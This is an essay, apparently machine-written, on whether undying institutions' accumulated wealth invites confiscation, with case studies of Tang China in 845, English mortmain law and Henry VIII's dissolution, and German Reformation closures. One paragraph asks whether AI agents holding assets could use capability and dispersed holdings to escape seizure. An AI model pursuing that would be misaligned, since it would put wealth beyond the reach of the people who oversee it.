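# Does Growing Wealth Provoke Its Own Seizure? Confiscation of Undying Institutions and What It Implies for AI Agents

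## The claim that accumulated wealth invites its own seizure

A perpetual holder is a property owner with no natural lifespan, such as a monastery, a charitable endowment or a business corporation. Many perpetual holders have grown very rich over the centuries, and rulers have seized the property of a good number of them, from the Buddhist monasteries of Tang China to the foreign oil companies of the 20th century. One reading of this record is that their wealth provoked the seizures. If that is right, seizure already limits how large such a fortune can grow, and nobody needs to design a limit.

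In expropriation, the harshest kind of taking, a state or someone with its backing takes property and pays nothing for it, or far less than it is worth. The list of victims is weaker evidence than it seems that growing wealth provokes expropriation, because rulers have also robbed many people who were neither undying nor especially rich.

### How an undying owner gets ahead

The French political philosopher Montesquieu gave the basic reason in *Of Laws in Relation to the Establishment of Religion*, Book XXV of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Private families die out, so they cannot keep their wealth for ever, but the clergy, he wrote, is "a family which cannot be extinct". Each death in a private family forces a transfer, and fortunes dwindle as heirs divide the estate, sell their parts to pay debts, or die without children. A monastery has no heirs, and its rules often forbid it to sell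 its property.

Lawyers call this mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". It means ownership by a body that never dies, sells or leaves heirs, so land it acquires rarely returns to the market. The word also covers the laws that restrict such ownership. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* article on mortmain, hosted by New Advent, gives an old Latin description of a religious community as an everlasting body that continues "as if in it no one may ever die". An individual monk, by contrast, became legally dead when he took his vows. Secular corporations have the same permanence as religious communities. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), a US Supreme Court opinion that Boucher reproduces, Chief Justice John Marshall listed "immortality" among their most important properties because it spares them from endlessly conveying property from hand to hand.

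Feudal kings had a financial reason to object to corporations owning land. Under English law the king was the ultimate lord of all land, and he profited when a tenant died without an heir or was attainted (convicted of a crime that cost him his estate). The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1810 explains that he would get no such profits from tenants who "can never be attainted or die." A corporation therefore needed a licence from the crown, and another from any intermediate lord, before it could buy land. According to Better Chancery's *Just when you thought the Mortmain law was dead*, a post on a Mississippi legal blog, Edward I's mortmain statutes of the late 1200s aimed to stop land from passing to the Church, where the king could not tax it.

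Rich donors kept paying monasteries for endless masses or sutras for their souls, as Gwern notes in *The Narrowing Circle*. Montesquieu worried about another source of monastic wealth, the life annuity. Someone with no family gives a monastery a sum of money and collects an income until death, after which the monastery keeps the capital. "These men play against the people," Montesquieu wrote, "but they hold the bank themselves." A monastery that sells such annuities for centuries accumulates the wealth of people without heirs.

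None of these advantages has to be large. If a holder starts with 0.1% of a country's wealth, and the holder's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than the economy, its share grows by about 2% a year. After *t* years, the share is about 0.1% × 1.02^*t*.

| Years | Share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 150 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 5.2% |
| 250 | 14% |
| 300 | 38% |

The holder passes 5% when 1.02^*t* reaches 50, which takes about 198 years. For the first century hardly anyone would notice. Now give a family exactly the same advantage, and let two heirs split each estate every 35 years. The family's share doubles in 35 years and then halves at the funeral, so no single heir is ever richer, relative to the country, than the founder was. (Families that leave everything to the eldest son do better, for as long as there is a son.)

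The growth in the table cannot continue forever, because the holder would own everything by around year 349. Long before that, the good land would run out, donors would lose interest, or a series of bad abbots would spend the income. Something must limit growth, so we cannot tell whether seizure did so just from the fact that no monastery ever owned a whole country.

### Growth, visibility, coalition, seizure

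The self-limiting claim is that seizure does much of the braking, and that growth sets it off. It has four steps:

1. A perpetual holder grows faster than the economy around it.
2. Its wealth becomes visible: outsiders know roughly how much there is, and where.
3. A coalition forms among people who expect to gain from taking it.
4. The coalition takes enough to undo the growth.

Each step from accumulation to seizure can fail. Land is easy to see and impossible to move, but other wealth can be hidden and moved. Montesquieu credited persecuted Jewish merchants with inventing the bill of exchange, a paper order for payment in another place. Spector, writing on Montesquieu's economic thought, describes how such instruments let owners take liquid wealth out of a sovereign's control. A holder of wealth in this form could grow richer for a long time without having anything easy to seize.

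A seizing coalition consists of the groups that jointly carry out an expropriation and then defend it, typically a ruler, his creditors and the buyers of the property. The defence matters as much as the seizure. A pious successor may give back an abbey that a king confiscated and kept, so selling it helps secure the confiscation by creating owners who will fight its return. Montesquieu saw this in French church lands after the Calvinist plunder of the 16th century. In *Theory of the Feudal Laws among the Franks*, Book XXXI of the same work, he asks what use it was for the clergy to reclaim estates from nobles who had already mortgaged them to others.

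A bigger holder offers such a coalition a bigger prize, but it can also pay for more allies. The Pepins, the family that came to rule the Franks in the 7th and 8th centuries, had held high church office, and by Montesquieu's account they at first treated the clergy more gently than their rivals did. If wealth buys protection faster than it attracts enemies, the argument fails at this step, and the richest holders are the safest. Gwern and the economist Philip Trammell have disagreed at length about how fast the risk rises with size, if it rises at all.

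In the compounding example, a holder that loses half its wealth but keeps its two-point advantage regains its old share in 35 years. One that loses 90% needs about 116 years. Even a severe confiscation is therefore only a temporary setback unless it also removes whatever made the holder grow. Montesquieu thought this cycle had occurred more than once in French history: "The clergy have been long acquiring, and have often refunded".

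### Three other explanations

The first Frankish round of that loop shows the difficulty because it seems to fit the claim so well. In the 6th century King Chilperic complained that the treasury was poor, that its riches had gone to the clergy, and that only the bishops really reigned. According to Montesquieu, by the 8th century the crown had given away the land it once used to reward soldiers, and the Church had acquired much of the rest. Charles Martel, who ruled in the king's name, took church lands for himself and his officers. Montesquieu even says that the problem was easier to cure because it had become so extreme, which is a version of the claim that accumulation limits itself.

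But his account contains three other explanations too.

Rulers in a fiscal crisis seize whatever is available. Martel had an army and no means to pay it. On this view, the empty treasury caused the seizure, and he took church land only because it was the most readily available asset.

A holder's wealth may also be seized because the holder has lost its protector or its legitimacy. The mayors of the palace, the officials who governed for the Frankish kings, stripped the churches because they did not dare attack the lords, who also had land but were armed. Charles Martel, one of these mayors, could ignore the clergy's hatred because the pope was courting him for help against the Lombards. Later churchmen put themselves under the protection of local lords, who defended them for a while and then joined in robbing them.

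Seizures can also be side effects of conquest or revolution. Montesquieu attributes the Normans' burning of religious houses to revenge for Charlemagne's persecution of their idols. By his account, the Normans were not reacting to the monasteries' share of the land.

This case also calls for care because one of Montesquieu's main sources is a letter that a group of bishops wrote more than a century after Martel, to a king whose army had just invaded. The bishops wanted the king to leave church land alone, and they cited a saint's vision of Martel tormented in hell. Montesquieu's remark that the clergy must have received all the land in the kingdom several times is surely not a measurement.

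The timing and targets of confiscations would help separate the four explanations. The fiscal account gains support if confiscations cluster around wars and defaults while rulers with full treasuries leave even enormous holders alone. It also gains support if the same rulers robbed bankers and merchants in the same years. If a holder with a strong patron keeps its wealth while an equally rich neighbor whose patron has just died loses it, protection explains the difference. If invaders or revolutionaries took everybody's estates, lay and clerical alike, accumulation explains little.

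The best evidence that accumulated wealth invites its own seizure would come from comparing perpetual holders in the same country and crisis, with similar standing at court, to see whether the large ones lost a greater proportion of their wealth than the small ones. Complaints about a holder's size would also help if they came well before the crisis, because people planning a seizure often complain about the owner's wealth to justify it. Holders that grew large and kept everything matter just as much, but they are harder to find because chroniclers had little to write about a monastery that nobody attacked.

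Two of these explanations can overlap. A holder that pays no tax and keeps buying previously taxed land will eventually help to empty the treasury, as Chilperic complained. In such a case, the fiscal crisis is how growth produces a coalition. It is a rival explanation only where the shortfall came from something else, such as a war whose cost far exceeded the lost revenue.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to believe. It holds that wealth affects whose property is seized, but not whether a seizure happens. A ruler who is bankrupt for reasons unconnected with any church, and who has to seize someone's property, will probably take it from whoever has the most within reach. The two versions look much the same to the holder, since being large is dangerous in both. But if the weaker version is right, a very rich holder in a solvent and peaceful state can go on compounding its wealth for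 centuries.

### Taking, taxing and limiting

People who write about these events tend to conflate several actions that governments take toward perpetual holders, though these actions have quite different effects on growth.

Outright confiscation reduces the stock of wealth but may not change the growth rate. A compensated taking changes what the holder owns, say from land to cash or bonds, and at a fair price leaves it as rich as before. Some takings fall between the two. Martel's son Pepin gave back what church land he could and let the occupiers stay on the rest if they paid the Church a tenth and twelve deniers for each house. Montesquieu calls this a palliative. It was closer to expropriation than to purchase, because the rent was small and hard to collect. Pepin had to issue a second order threatening the occupiers with forfeiture if they did not pay.

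Break-up splits one holder into several. This reduces the power that comes with size, but it doesn't make the owners poorer if they still own all the pieces.

Taxation reduces the rate at which wealth grows. In the example above, an annual tax that lowers the holder's growth by two percentage points keeps its share at 0.1% permanently, without any confiscation. This limits the holder's share more effectively than taking 90% of its wealth once a century. It is also much less dramatic, so a list of famous seizures may omit the most effective checks.

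Limits on acquisition also lower the growth rate, by closing off new land or new gifts. If gifts supply half of the two-point advantage and the law bans them, the holder needs about 393 years to reach 5% instead of 198. Montesquieu preferred this approach. He wanted to make the clergy's existing property inviolable but keep the clergy from acquiring new inheritances, mainly by raising the fees that princes and nobles charged when land passed into mortmain. As evidence, he wrote that the clergy had acquired everything in Castile, where the prince collected no such fee, less in Aragon, which had some fees, and less still in France, where both the prince and the nobles collected them.

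He gives no figures for any of the three. If he had the order right, it weakens the self-limiting claim. France had the smallest clerical share but confiscated its church lands in 1789, before Spain began selling its own, whereas Castile would have come first if size alone decided the order.

AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps. They could manage assets or one day own them, and they too would have no natural lifespan. Would their visible wealth unite the same coalitions against them, or would greater capability and widely dispersed holdings let them escape seizure?

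## Tang China's seizure of Buddhist monasteries in 845

In 845 Emperor Wuzong of the Tang dynasty (618–907) closed nearly all of China's Buddhist monasteries. His government took their land, melted down their bells and statues, and returned several hundred thousand monks, nuns and slaves to the tax registers. The monasteries had been gathering wealth for more than four centuries, so this looks like a clear case of growing wealth provoking its own seizure. It was the third of four such suppressions, so China is a good place to look for a cycle.

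### How the monasteries grew rich

Buddhist law assigned a monastery's goods permanently to the Three Jewels (the Buddha, his teaching and the community of monks), so no monk could sell the land. Popular belief also protected it. As Gernet explains in the economic history *Buddhism in Chinese Society* (1995; French original 1956), people expected anyone who took such property to suffer in hell and be reborn as an animal or a slave.

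Monks and nuns paid no regular taxes and owed no corvée, the unpaid labour that the state demanded of ordinary households. Only some of their land was tax-exempt, although it is often described as if all of it were. Emperors granted exemptions one at a time, mostly to monasteries they had officially recognised. One Central Asian monastery paid heavy taxes on its servants, and in 811 the government refused to exempt mills owned by the capital's monks. Still, enough land escaped tax that people could shelter an estate by donating it, and one emperor ordered the confiscation of estates that officials and farmers had given to monasteries.

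Monasteries gained peasant land through debt. In a contract of 907 from Dunhuang, an oasis town in the far northwest, a farmer who owes a monk two measures of wheat and one of millet cannot pay, so he hands over about a quarter of a hectare for two years. The farmer continues to pay the land tax on it.

The big monasteries also owned water mills, pawnshops and slaves. Some of the slaves were pardoned convicts, whom rulers gave to monasteries as an act of piety. The mills stood mainly around the two capitals, Chang'an and Luoyang, where princes and high officials also owned mills. A Tang princess went to court against some monks over a group of mills. The judge ruled for the monks, but a prefect who was afraid of her overturned the verdict.

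### The Inexhaustible Treasury

The Huadu monastery in Chang'an ran a lending fund called the Inexhaustible Treasury. Donors gave money, the monks lent it, and the repayments went back into the fund, so in principle a gift never ran out. At the start of each year, great Buddhist families sent cartloads of cash to it and to a sister fund at the Fuxian monastery. In 713 the emperor confiscated the goods of both.

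The cartloads were conspicuous, and Gernet has no doubt that they were one of the reasons. But the Huadu monks also belonged to the Three Stages movement, whose teachings earlier rulers had restricted as unorthodox, and the newly enthroned emperor was hostile to Buddhist expansion. In the same year he ordered the destruction of every unrecognised Buddhist establishment in the prefectures, though the order seems to have had no effect. In 714 he returned 12,000 fraudulent clergy to lay life.

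The government treated another monastic lender more leniently. In the early 9th century, pawnshops that a monk had set up at the Futian monastery paid out more than 100,000 strings of cash a year, each nominally of 1,000 copper coins. The government responded in 817 by limiting everyone's cash holdings to 5,000 strings, including those of officials and merchants as well as monasteries. So a large monastic bank could survive if its doctrine was respectable, though this conclusion rests on only two cases.

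### A state that sold its own tax base

The general An Lushan rebelled in 755, and the war lasted until 763. Desperate for money, the government sold ordination certificates, which legally made the buyer a monk and exempted him from tax and corvée labor. One official raised a million strings of cash in ten days by selling them. Gernet guesses that each certificate sold for 50 to 100 strings and that these sales alone created perhaps 20,000 new clergy. The state gave up years of future tax revenue for immediate cash, and most of the buyers were well-to-do peasants, the people it most needed to tax.

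Provincial governors copied the idea for their own profit. In 824 a governor named Wang Zhixing opened an ordination platform at Sizhou and charged two strings of cash per person. Customers paid, took their certificate and went home without further ceremony. Li Deyu, who governed a neighbouring region, had travellers questioned at a river crossing and found more than a hundred of these customers in one day. Li, who twenty years later was Wuzong's most trusted minister, warned the court that it would lose 600,000 grown men.

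In 780 an official called Peng Yan had already proposed a milder remedy. Each Buddhist or Daoist monk under the age of fifty would pay four bolts of silk a year, and each nun two, and they would be liable for corvée like anyone else. He thought this would raise at least a third as much as existing taxes did. The emperor praised the plan but did not adopt it. The tax might have limited monastic growth, but it would also have annoyed a great many devout families every year.

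Wuzong came to the throne in 840. In 843 his armies defeated the Uighurs, a steppe people on the northern frontier, at a cost that nearly bankrupted the treasury. He also had to put down a rebellion at home. His officials began expelling clergy in earnest in 843. They destroyed the mountain hermitages and rural chapels first and the great monasteries last, sparing a few for imperial ceremonies.

This sequence is odd if the aim was simply to take the most wealth quickly, because the small places had the least to take. But they also had no imperial recognition, and earlier emperors had gone after them for the same reason. When an order of 727 to demolish village chapels reached one county, the magistrate was drunk and killed the men who tried to carry it out, so most of the chapels there survived. Official status protected the rich monasteries until the emperor withdrew it.

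Once Emperor Wuzong moved against the monasteries, the government had an obvious use for their metal. It had long been short of copper for coins, and a single giant statue could contain many tons. In 845 the imperial secretariat proposed sending copper statues and bells to the mint, turning the iron ones into farm tools, and delivering the gold and silver to the finance ministry. The next year a decree allowed new Buddhist statues only in clay or wood.

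### The numbers in the edict

According to Wuzong's edict, the state seized about 4,600 monasteries, 40,000 smaller shrines and 150,000 dependants, chiefly slaves, and returned 260,500 monks and nuns to the tax rolls. Gernet thinks the clergy figure covers only the large monasteries, so he adds 100,000 for the shrines and reaches about 360,000, a little over 1% of the population. An official writing in 851 said 270,000 had been returned to lay life. The three figures for the clergy are of the same order of magnitude.

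The figure for confiscated land is not credible. One Tang compilation says that the government confiscated several tens of millions of *qing*, a unit of about 5.4 hectares, but the whole empire had no more than 14 million *qing* under cultivation a century earlier.

Gernet therefore estimates the area in two other ways. He first assumes that each of the 4,600 monasteries held 30 *qing*, or 138,000 in all, and concludes that monasteries and shrines together held at most 200,000. Monks also held land privately, which would add another 108,000 if all 360,000 clergy had the 0.3 *qing* that the law allotted to a monk. His second estimate is based on labour. The government gave each freed slave one *qing* of the confiscated land, so Gernet assumes that each monastic worker had farmed about that much. Counting some 250,000 workers and allowing a smaller area for the women, he arrives at a maximum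 of 300,000 *qing*, or about 2% of the empire's farmland.

The two methods agree, but the labour figure is uncertain. It rests on a claim by the poet and official Du Mu that the monasteries' free dependants were as numerous as the laicised clergy. Taken literally, his claim implies about half a million workers, including slaves, and raises the estimated share of farmland towards 4%. Gernet also suggests that the monks' land was so good that it may have produced over 10% of all grain and garden crops. That would require yields five times the average on 2% of the land, which is hard to believe.

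Either way, the monasteries held a few percent of the land, not the "seven- or eight-tenths" of the empire's wealth that one official had alleged in 707. This modest share caused such alarm partly because it was so unevenly spread. An inspector in the early 6th century reported that monasteries had taken a third of the inhabited land in Luoyang within a few years of the court's arrival, and in 695 monks were accused of holding most of the land and buildings around the capital. The men who might organise a seizure lived there and judged the monasteries by what they could see from their own estates.

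They also wrote the records. Overmyer (1995), in a review also titled *Buddhism in Chinese Society*, notes that Gernet relies mostly on officials and scholars outside Buddhism and stays close to their critical view. Silk (1999) complains in *Marginal Notes on a Study of Buddhism, Economy and Society in China* that Gernet sometimes adopts their prejudices. A monk answering one such critic in the 620s gave a different account of who was costing the country money, saying that an official's wife spent enough on face powder in one day to feed a monk for ten days.

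### Money or religion?

Many historians consider economic motives the most important. Chen (1956) wrote a long article on them, *The Economic Background of the Hui-ch'ang Suppression of Buddhism* (Hui-ch'ang, or Huichang, was Wuzong's reign period). *The socio-economic rationale behind Buddhist persecutions* calls economic strain, especially in hard times, the ultimate cause of the persecutions. Officials had complained about the monasteries well before the crisis. Li Deyu's father, also a chief minister, had estimated that three peasants were feeding seven idlers, including monks.

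Officials had complained since the 5th century that monks ate without ploughing, and most emperors had kept endowing monasteries anyway. The complaint is therefore too old to explain why the seizure came in 845.

*Buddhism in Late Tang* stresses the emperor instead. Wuzong was a committed Daoist who hated the sight of Buddhist monks, and his decree blamed their foreign religion for the moral and economic decline of earlier dynasties. He also suppressed Zoroastrians, Manichaeans and Nestorian Christians, whose temples were probably too poor to fund a war. He spared the Daoist monasteries, although their clergy received the same land allotments as Buddhist monks and Peng Yan had wanted to tax both. The treasury's needs alone gave him no reason to exempt them. But the Daoists also had less to take, so we can't tell whether their smaller wealth or the emperor's favour protected them.

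The fiscal explanation also depends on monasteries having been an economic burden. *Buddhism in the Economic History of China* (He 2011) disputes this, arguing that they were economically active and useful to the state. Gernet himself credits them with bringing neglected land into cultivation. If so, closing them destroyed some of the wealth the government was after, which is easier to explain by religious zeal than by a fiscal motive.

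Wuzong probably needed both motives. His ministers could show him that the monasteries were worth seizing, but they could have made the same case to any of his predecessors.

### The monasteries come back

Wuzong died in April 846, aged 31, and his successor reversed the policy. In 851 an official named Sun Qiao begged the new emperor to stop former monks from resuming their vows and to halt the rebuilding of monasteries, but the emperor ignored him.

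The confiscation had few powerful defenders. Freed slaves with a few hectares each could not protect it as a class of rich buyers might have. Much of the metal was gone for good, but donors still believed that gifts brought blessings, and monks' legal privileges had not changed. By the early 11th century China had about 459,000 clergy, more than in 845. A count in 1291 found 42,318 monasteries and shrines, compared with 44,600 at the time of the edict.

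The old concentration of monastic land around Chang'an and Luoyang did not return. The centre of monastic wealth moved south with the wider economy, and in 12th-century Fuzhou, on the southeast coast, monasteries held 17% of the farmland and a third of the hills. The Song dynasty, which ruled by then, mostly drew income from this wealth instead of confiscating it. It sold so many ordination certificates that merchants used them as money, and from 1145 it charged monks an annual fee, as Peng Yan had proposed. The fee was up to 15 strings and brought in roughly 500,000 strings a year. The Song did take land in places, and a commissioner sent to the southeast in 1150 sequestered enough to yield 340,000 strings. But the traditional list of great suppressions ends in 955.

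### Four suppressions in five centuries

| Date | Emperor | Territory | Pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | Taiwu of Northern Wei | North China | War and rebellion; the emperor's Daoism |
| 574–577 | Wu of Northern Zhou | The northwest, then the whole north | War with rival states; peasants becoming monks to avoid tax |
| 845 | Wuzong of Tang | The whole empire | Cost of the Uighur war; the emperor's Daoism |
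| 955 | Shizong of Later Zhou | North China | Shortage of copper coin |

The first ban, Taiwu's, came before the monasteries had grown very large. Gernet counts fewer than 2,000 monasteries at the start of the 5th century and over 8,000 by about 476, so most of that growth may have followed the ban. At least at first, Taiwu wanted manpower from the monks. *The socio-economic rationale behind Buddhist persecutions* quotes chronicles in which he returns monks under fifty to lay life because they are numerous and strong enough for military service and labour.

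The second suppression, under Emperor Wu, fits the self-limiting claim better. In the mid-6th century the clergy in the north supposedly reached two million or more, most of them peasants who had joined to avoid taxes. Wu closed Daoist houses too, so religious favouritism is a poor explanation. In 955 the motive was openly monetary. Shizong began his decree by stating that nobody had minted coins for a long time. He ordered the population to hand over copper statues and utensils within fifty days in return for payment, and set the death penalty for anyone who held back five pounds. His officials closed 3,336 monasteries that lacked imperial recognition and left the recognised ones open.

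Monasteries recovered quickly after each of the earlier suppressions. Some 25 years after the ban of 574–577, there were again about 230,000 clergy and nearly 4,000 large monasteries. The number of large monasteries then stayed between roughly 3,700 and 5,400 for almost 250 years, through rebellions and bankruptcies, and no emperor closed them all until Wuzong. If regrowth had set off the next seizure, that seizure should have come within a generation or two.

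The suppressions came about 130, 270 and 110 years apart, and these gaps don't follow the monasteries' growth. The timing depended much more on who was emperor and what he was short of, and each policy lapsed or softened within a few years of the emperor's death. A monastery could be safe for two centuries and then lose everything, without having grown at all, because of who inherited the throne.

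## The closing of monasteries in Reformation England and Germany

Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed every monastery in England and Wales, some 800 houses including friaries, and took their property. Many German princes closed most of the monasteries in their lands around the same time. These closures lasted, unlike Wuzong's in China, which lapsed within a few years. The English case also shows how gentler ways of restraining the Church worked out, because English kings had been trying them for more than 250 years.

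### The mortmain statutes and their licences

By the 13th century, English landowners had found a way to shed the military service and other duties they owed their lords, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mortmain, statute of*. A man gave his land to a monastery and received it back as the monastery's tenant. A revision of Magna Carta prohibited this in 1217.

Edward I went much further on 14 November 1279, when his Statute of Mortmain banned every permanent grant of land to religious houses and churchmen. According to *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (2023), the ban also covered rents and the right to appoint a parish priest. The drafters evidently expected evasion, because the statute, as translated in *Edward I*, forbids anyone to appropriate land "artfully and craftily". Anyone who broke the law forfeited the land. The immediate lord had the first claim to it, then the lord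 above him, and finally the king, so the people most likely to notice a breach had a reason to act on it.

A total ban made it hard for the king to favour particular abbeys, and from 1280 the crown granted licences for individual gifts. A royal official asked a local jury what the king and other lords would lose by the gift, and the king approved it if the loss was tolerable. Later a monastery could get a general licence to acquire land up to a fixed yearly value. Kings increasingly used the licences to raise money, though that was not their original purpose. Edward's ban thus became something like the fees Montesquieu later recommended.

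Monasteries also avoided the law by having friendly laymen hold land on their behalf. A statute of 1391 closed this gap and extended the rules to guilds and town governments, which were also perpetual bodies.

It is hard to say how much all this slowed the Church's acquisition of land. Some historians doubt that it was still gaining land at a threatening rate by 1279. *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (2012) warns that the licences support only the crudest statistics, especially in the early years, before the crown had settled on a standard form. Monasteries attracted fewer gifts in the later Middle Ages, but other changes also worked against them. Donors increasingly preferred chantries, endowments that paid a priest to say masses for the donor's soul, and land brought in less rent after the Black Death of 1348–49. Whatever the reason, the main period of monastic growth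 in England ended long before Henry VIII was born.

### Who lost their land before the Reformation

English kings did take some religious property in these centuries, though they didn't start with the richest houses.

The Knights Templar were a crusading order with estates all over Europe. Philip IV of France arrested the French Templars in October 1307, one year after he had expelled the Jews from his kingdom and seized their goods. This sequence suggests that he needed money and took it from groups with few defenders. Edward II arrested the English Templars a few months later, under pressure from the pope, and collected the income from their estates. The pope dissolved the order in 1312 and assigned its land to another military order, the Hospitallers. The English Parliament confirmed the transfer in 1324, on the principle that donors had given the land for holy purposes. The Hospitallers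 never got all of it, but most of the wealth passed from one perpetual holder to another.

The alien priories were English branches of foreign monasteries, mostly French ones. Whenever England was at war with France, the king had an excuse to seize them and collect their rents, as Edward I did in the 1290s and Edward III did for decades from 1337. Parliament made the seizure permanent in 1414. Most were small, and they were vulnerable because they sent money to the enemy. Those that had bought legal status as English houses generally survived. Much of the confiscated land went to new religious and educational foundations, including Eton College and King's College, Cambridge.

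The great English abbeys meanwhile kept their estates. In 1410, chroniclers report, members of the House of Commons proposed that the king confiscate the lands of bishops and abbots. They calculated that this would support 15 new earls, 1,500 knights, 6,200 squires and 100 almshouses. A potential coalition had therefore worked out how to divide the lands 126 years before the seizure. Henry IV refused. The proposal drew on the ideas of the Lollards, whom the Church condemned as heretics, and a king who had taken his throne by force could hardly risk siding with them.

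Henry VI faced a worse financial crisis. His government owed about £372,000 by 1449, several times its yearly income, but he didn't close the monasteries either.

### From a tax survey to a general closure

Henry VIII broke with the pope because the pope would not annul his first marriage. In 1534 Parliament declared the king head of the Church in England and gave him a new tax of one-tenth of the yearly income of every church office and religious house. To assess the tax, commissioners, many of them local gentry, went through church accounts during 1535 and produced the *Valor Ecclesiasticus*, the most complete survey of church income in England up to that time.

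The survey put the monasteries' net income at about £136,000 a year, more than the crown's ordinary revenue of around £100,000. The new tax would bring in about £13,600 of this, while confiscation would bring in ten times as much. The king also now had a list of the monasteries' estates, compiled by men from the class that would later buy the land.

Thomas Cromwell, the king's chief minister, had already helped Cardinal Wolsey close about thirty small monasteries in the 1520s, with the pope's permission, to pay for two colleges. In 1535 he sent out a second set of visitors to inspect the monks' morals, and, as expected, they reported a great deal of vice.

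In early 1536, Parliament passed the first suppression act, which gave the king all houses worth less than £200 a year. Its preamble described monks in small houses as living in sin and the "great solemn monasteries" as keeping religion in good order. Monks' conduct is unlikely to have depended on whether their house was worth £200 a year, but the threshold split the monasteries' defenders, because the abbots of the larger houses sat in the House of Lords and had been told that they were safe. Monks from the closed houses could move to a larger one or leave monastic life, and the king let dozens of small houses stay open, usually for a fee.

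In October 1536 a revolt broke out in Lincolnshire and spread across the north. The rebels, perhaps 30,000, called it the Pilgrimage of Grace. They had several grievances, including taxes, but they also put monks back into some of the suppressed houses and demanded the return of the rest. Their leader, a lawyer named Robert Aske, later told his interrogators that the northern abbeys had given great alms to the poor. He also feared that the rents would now go to the south. The monasteries' spending had evidently won them allies. The king's army was badly outnumbered, so the Duke of Norfolk promised a pardon and a parliament, and the rebels went home. After fresh disturbances early in 1537, Henry had Aske and about 200 others executed.

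Henry VIII's government executed several abbots and priors for treason. A corporation could not be attainted, so a monastery should not have lost its land for its abbot's treason. The government took the land anyway, as if the abbot had owned it himself.

In April 1537 the abbot of Furness, whose monks had been involved in the revolt, avoided a trial by signing his monastery over to the king. This became the standard method, and from late 1537 royal agents travelled from house to house collecting deeds of surrender, including those of the great abbeys that the preamble had praised. A monk who signed typically got a pension of around £5 a year, and an abbot could get £100 or more. A monastery had no natural lifespan, but it depended on mortal members, most of whom chose a pension over the risk of execution. An act of 1539 confirmed the king's title. The abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester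 did not cooperate, and the king had them hanged later that year. Waltham Abbey, the last house, surrendered in March 1540.

### Why Mary I could not give the land back

Henry sold the estates. If he had kept them and lived on the rents, the crown would have been much less dependent on Parliament for taxes. Large-scale sales began around 1540, and the wars of 1542–46 against Scotland and France sped them up. The usual price was twenty years' purchase, meaning twenty times the yearly rent. At that price the whole monastic income was worth about £2.7 million, and the wars cost around £2 million. By Henry's death in 1547 the crown had parted with roughly two-thirds of the monastic land.

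The buyers were courtiers, lawyers, merchants and above all country gentry, often from families that already leased the land or managed it for the monks. Many had no objection to Catholic doctrine. Buyers usually held the land directly from the king on feudal terms, so when an owner died and left a child as heir, the crown could profit from the estate again. Edward I had objected in 1279 to losing this income.

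The sales could have been reversed in 1553, when Henry's daughter Mary came to the throne. She was a devout Catholic who wanted to restore both the pope's authority and the monasteries. But the men who had bought the land, or their sons, sat in both houses of Parliament, and they would not readmit the pope until he let them keep the land. He agreed in 1554. The act that restored his authority in England also confirmed the owners' titles and threatened penalties against anyone who challenged them in a church court.

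Mary could give back only what the crown still held. She refounded Westminster Abbey and a handful of other houses, with perhaps a hundred monks and nuns in total, and her half-sister Elizabeth closed them again in 1559. So even a sincere ruler with the pope's support could not undo the seizure less than twenty years after it happened. Governments in France, Spain and Mexico later sold seized church property to private buyers on an even larger scale.

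The sales also changed local economies. In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (2021), Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer used the income recorded in the *Valor* to compare parishes where monasteries had held property with parishes where they had not. The former monastic parishes later had more gentry, more agricultural innovation and higher yields. A larger share of their people worked outside farming, and eventually they had more industry. The researchers argue that this happened because monastic land was relatively free of old feudal tenancies, but mortmain had kept it off the market. The dissolution allowed people to buy it, while feudal tenures survived on other land, in some cases into the 20th century.

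Monks did not settle at random, so their land may have had lasting advantages that affect the comparison between parishes. That comparison also cannot measure how much richer England became, since a mill in one parish may have replaced a mill in the next. The benefits took generations to arrive, so Henry can hardly have been seeking them. The study does show that the buyers' class prospered where monastic land came up for sale, which helps explain why nobody managed to take the land back.

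### The price of a church's blessing

Germany belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a federation of hundreds of partly independent territories, so no single king could close all its monasteries at once. From the 1520s, each prince had to decide whether to follow Martin Luther, which gives economists many cases to compare instead of one.

Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious competition and reallocation*, treat the decision as a change of supplier. They describe one market in which believers buy salvation with money, time and effort, and another in which rulers buy legitimacy. A church tells people that God wants them to obey their prince, and in return the prince gives it protection, land, tax exemptions and a share of political power. Before 1517 the Catholic Church was the only seller in both markets, and it used that monopoly to demand more from believers and rulers.

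Luther taught that faith alone saved people, which made most of the Church's expensive apparatus unnecessary. The working-paper version, *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2017), by Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, explains how his arrival also reduced what rulers had to give the Church in return for legitimacy. Protestant preachers cast doubt on Catholic theology and drew away believers, so a Catholic blessing was worth less and fewer people cared about it. A prince could also play the two churches off against each other. The Catholic Church couldn't simply match the Protestants' terms, because its privileges rested on doctrine, and a church that changes its doctrine to keep support loses credibility.

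The model is verbal, but a numerical example makes its implications easier to see. Suppose a prince would gain 100 from closing his monasteries and lose 30 through lawsuits and unrest. If the Church's support is worth 90 to him, he leaves the monasteries alone. If a rival church appears and the value of the old one's support falls to 40, he closes them, although they are no richer than before. He would also have closed them if their wealth had grown from 100 to 130 and the Church's support had kept its value. Both a fall in legitimacy and a rise in wealth can therefore set off a seizure, so we have to find out which of them changed. Wealth also matters when legitimacy falls, because a prince whose monasteries were worth only 60 would still have left them alone.

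### What the German princes took

Cantoni and colleagues recorded where 3,094 monasteries were and when each opened and closed, then counted how many were open each year within 25 kilometres of each of more than 2,200 towns. The average number per town was quite steady before 1517. By 1600 it had fallen by more than two-thirds around towns whose rulers turned Protestant, and by much less around towns whose rulers stayed Catholic.

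| Territory | Year of reform | Nearby monasteries closed by 1600 | What the ruler got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 1526 | 76% | 40% of monastic wealth |
| Electoral Saxony | 1527 | 92% | No clear personal gain |
| Württemberg | 1534 | 67% | Income of 40,000 guilders |
| East Frisia | 1535 | 92% | A summer residence, among others |
| Ducal Saxony | 1539 | 96% | 150,000 guilders from sales |
| Palatinate | 1546 | 60% | 100,000 guilders a year |
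| Baden | 1555 | 32% | No clear personal gain |

A former monk in Württemberg received a pension of 25 guilders a year, about what a skilled worker earned in 254 days.

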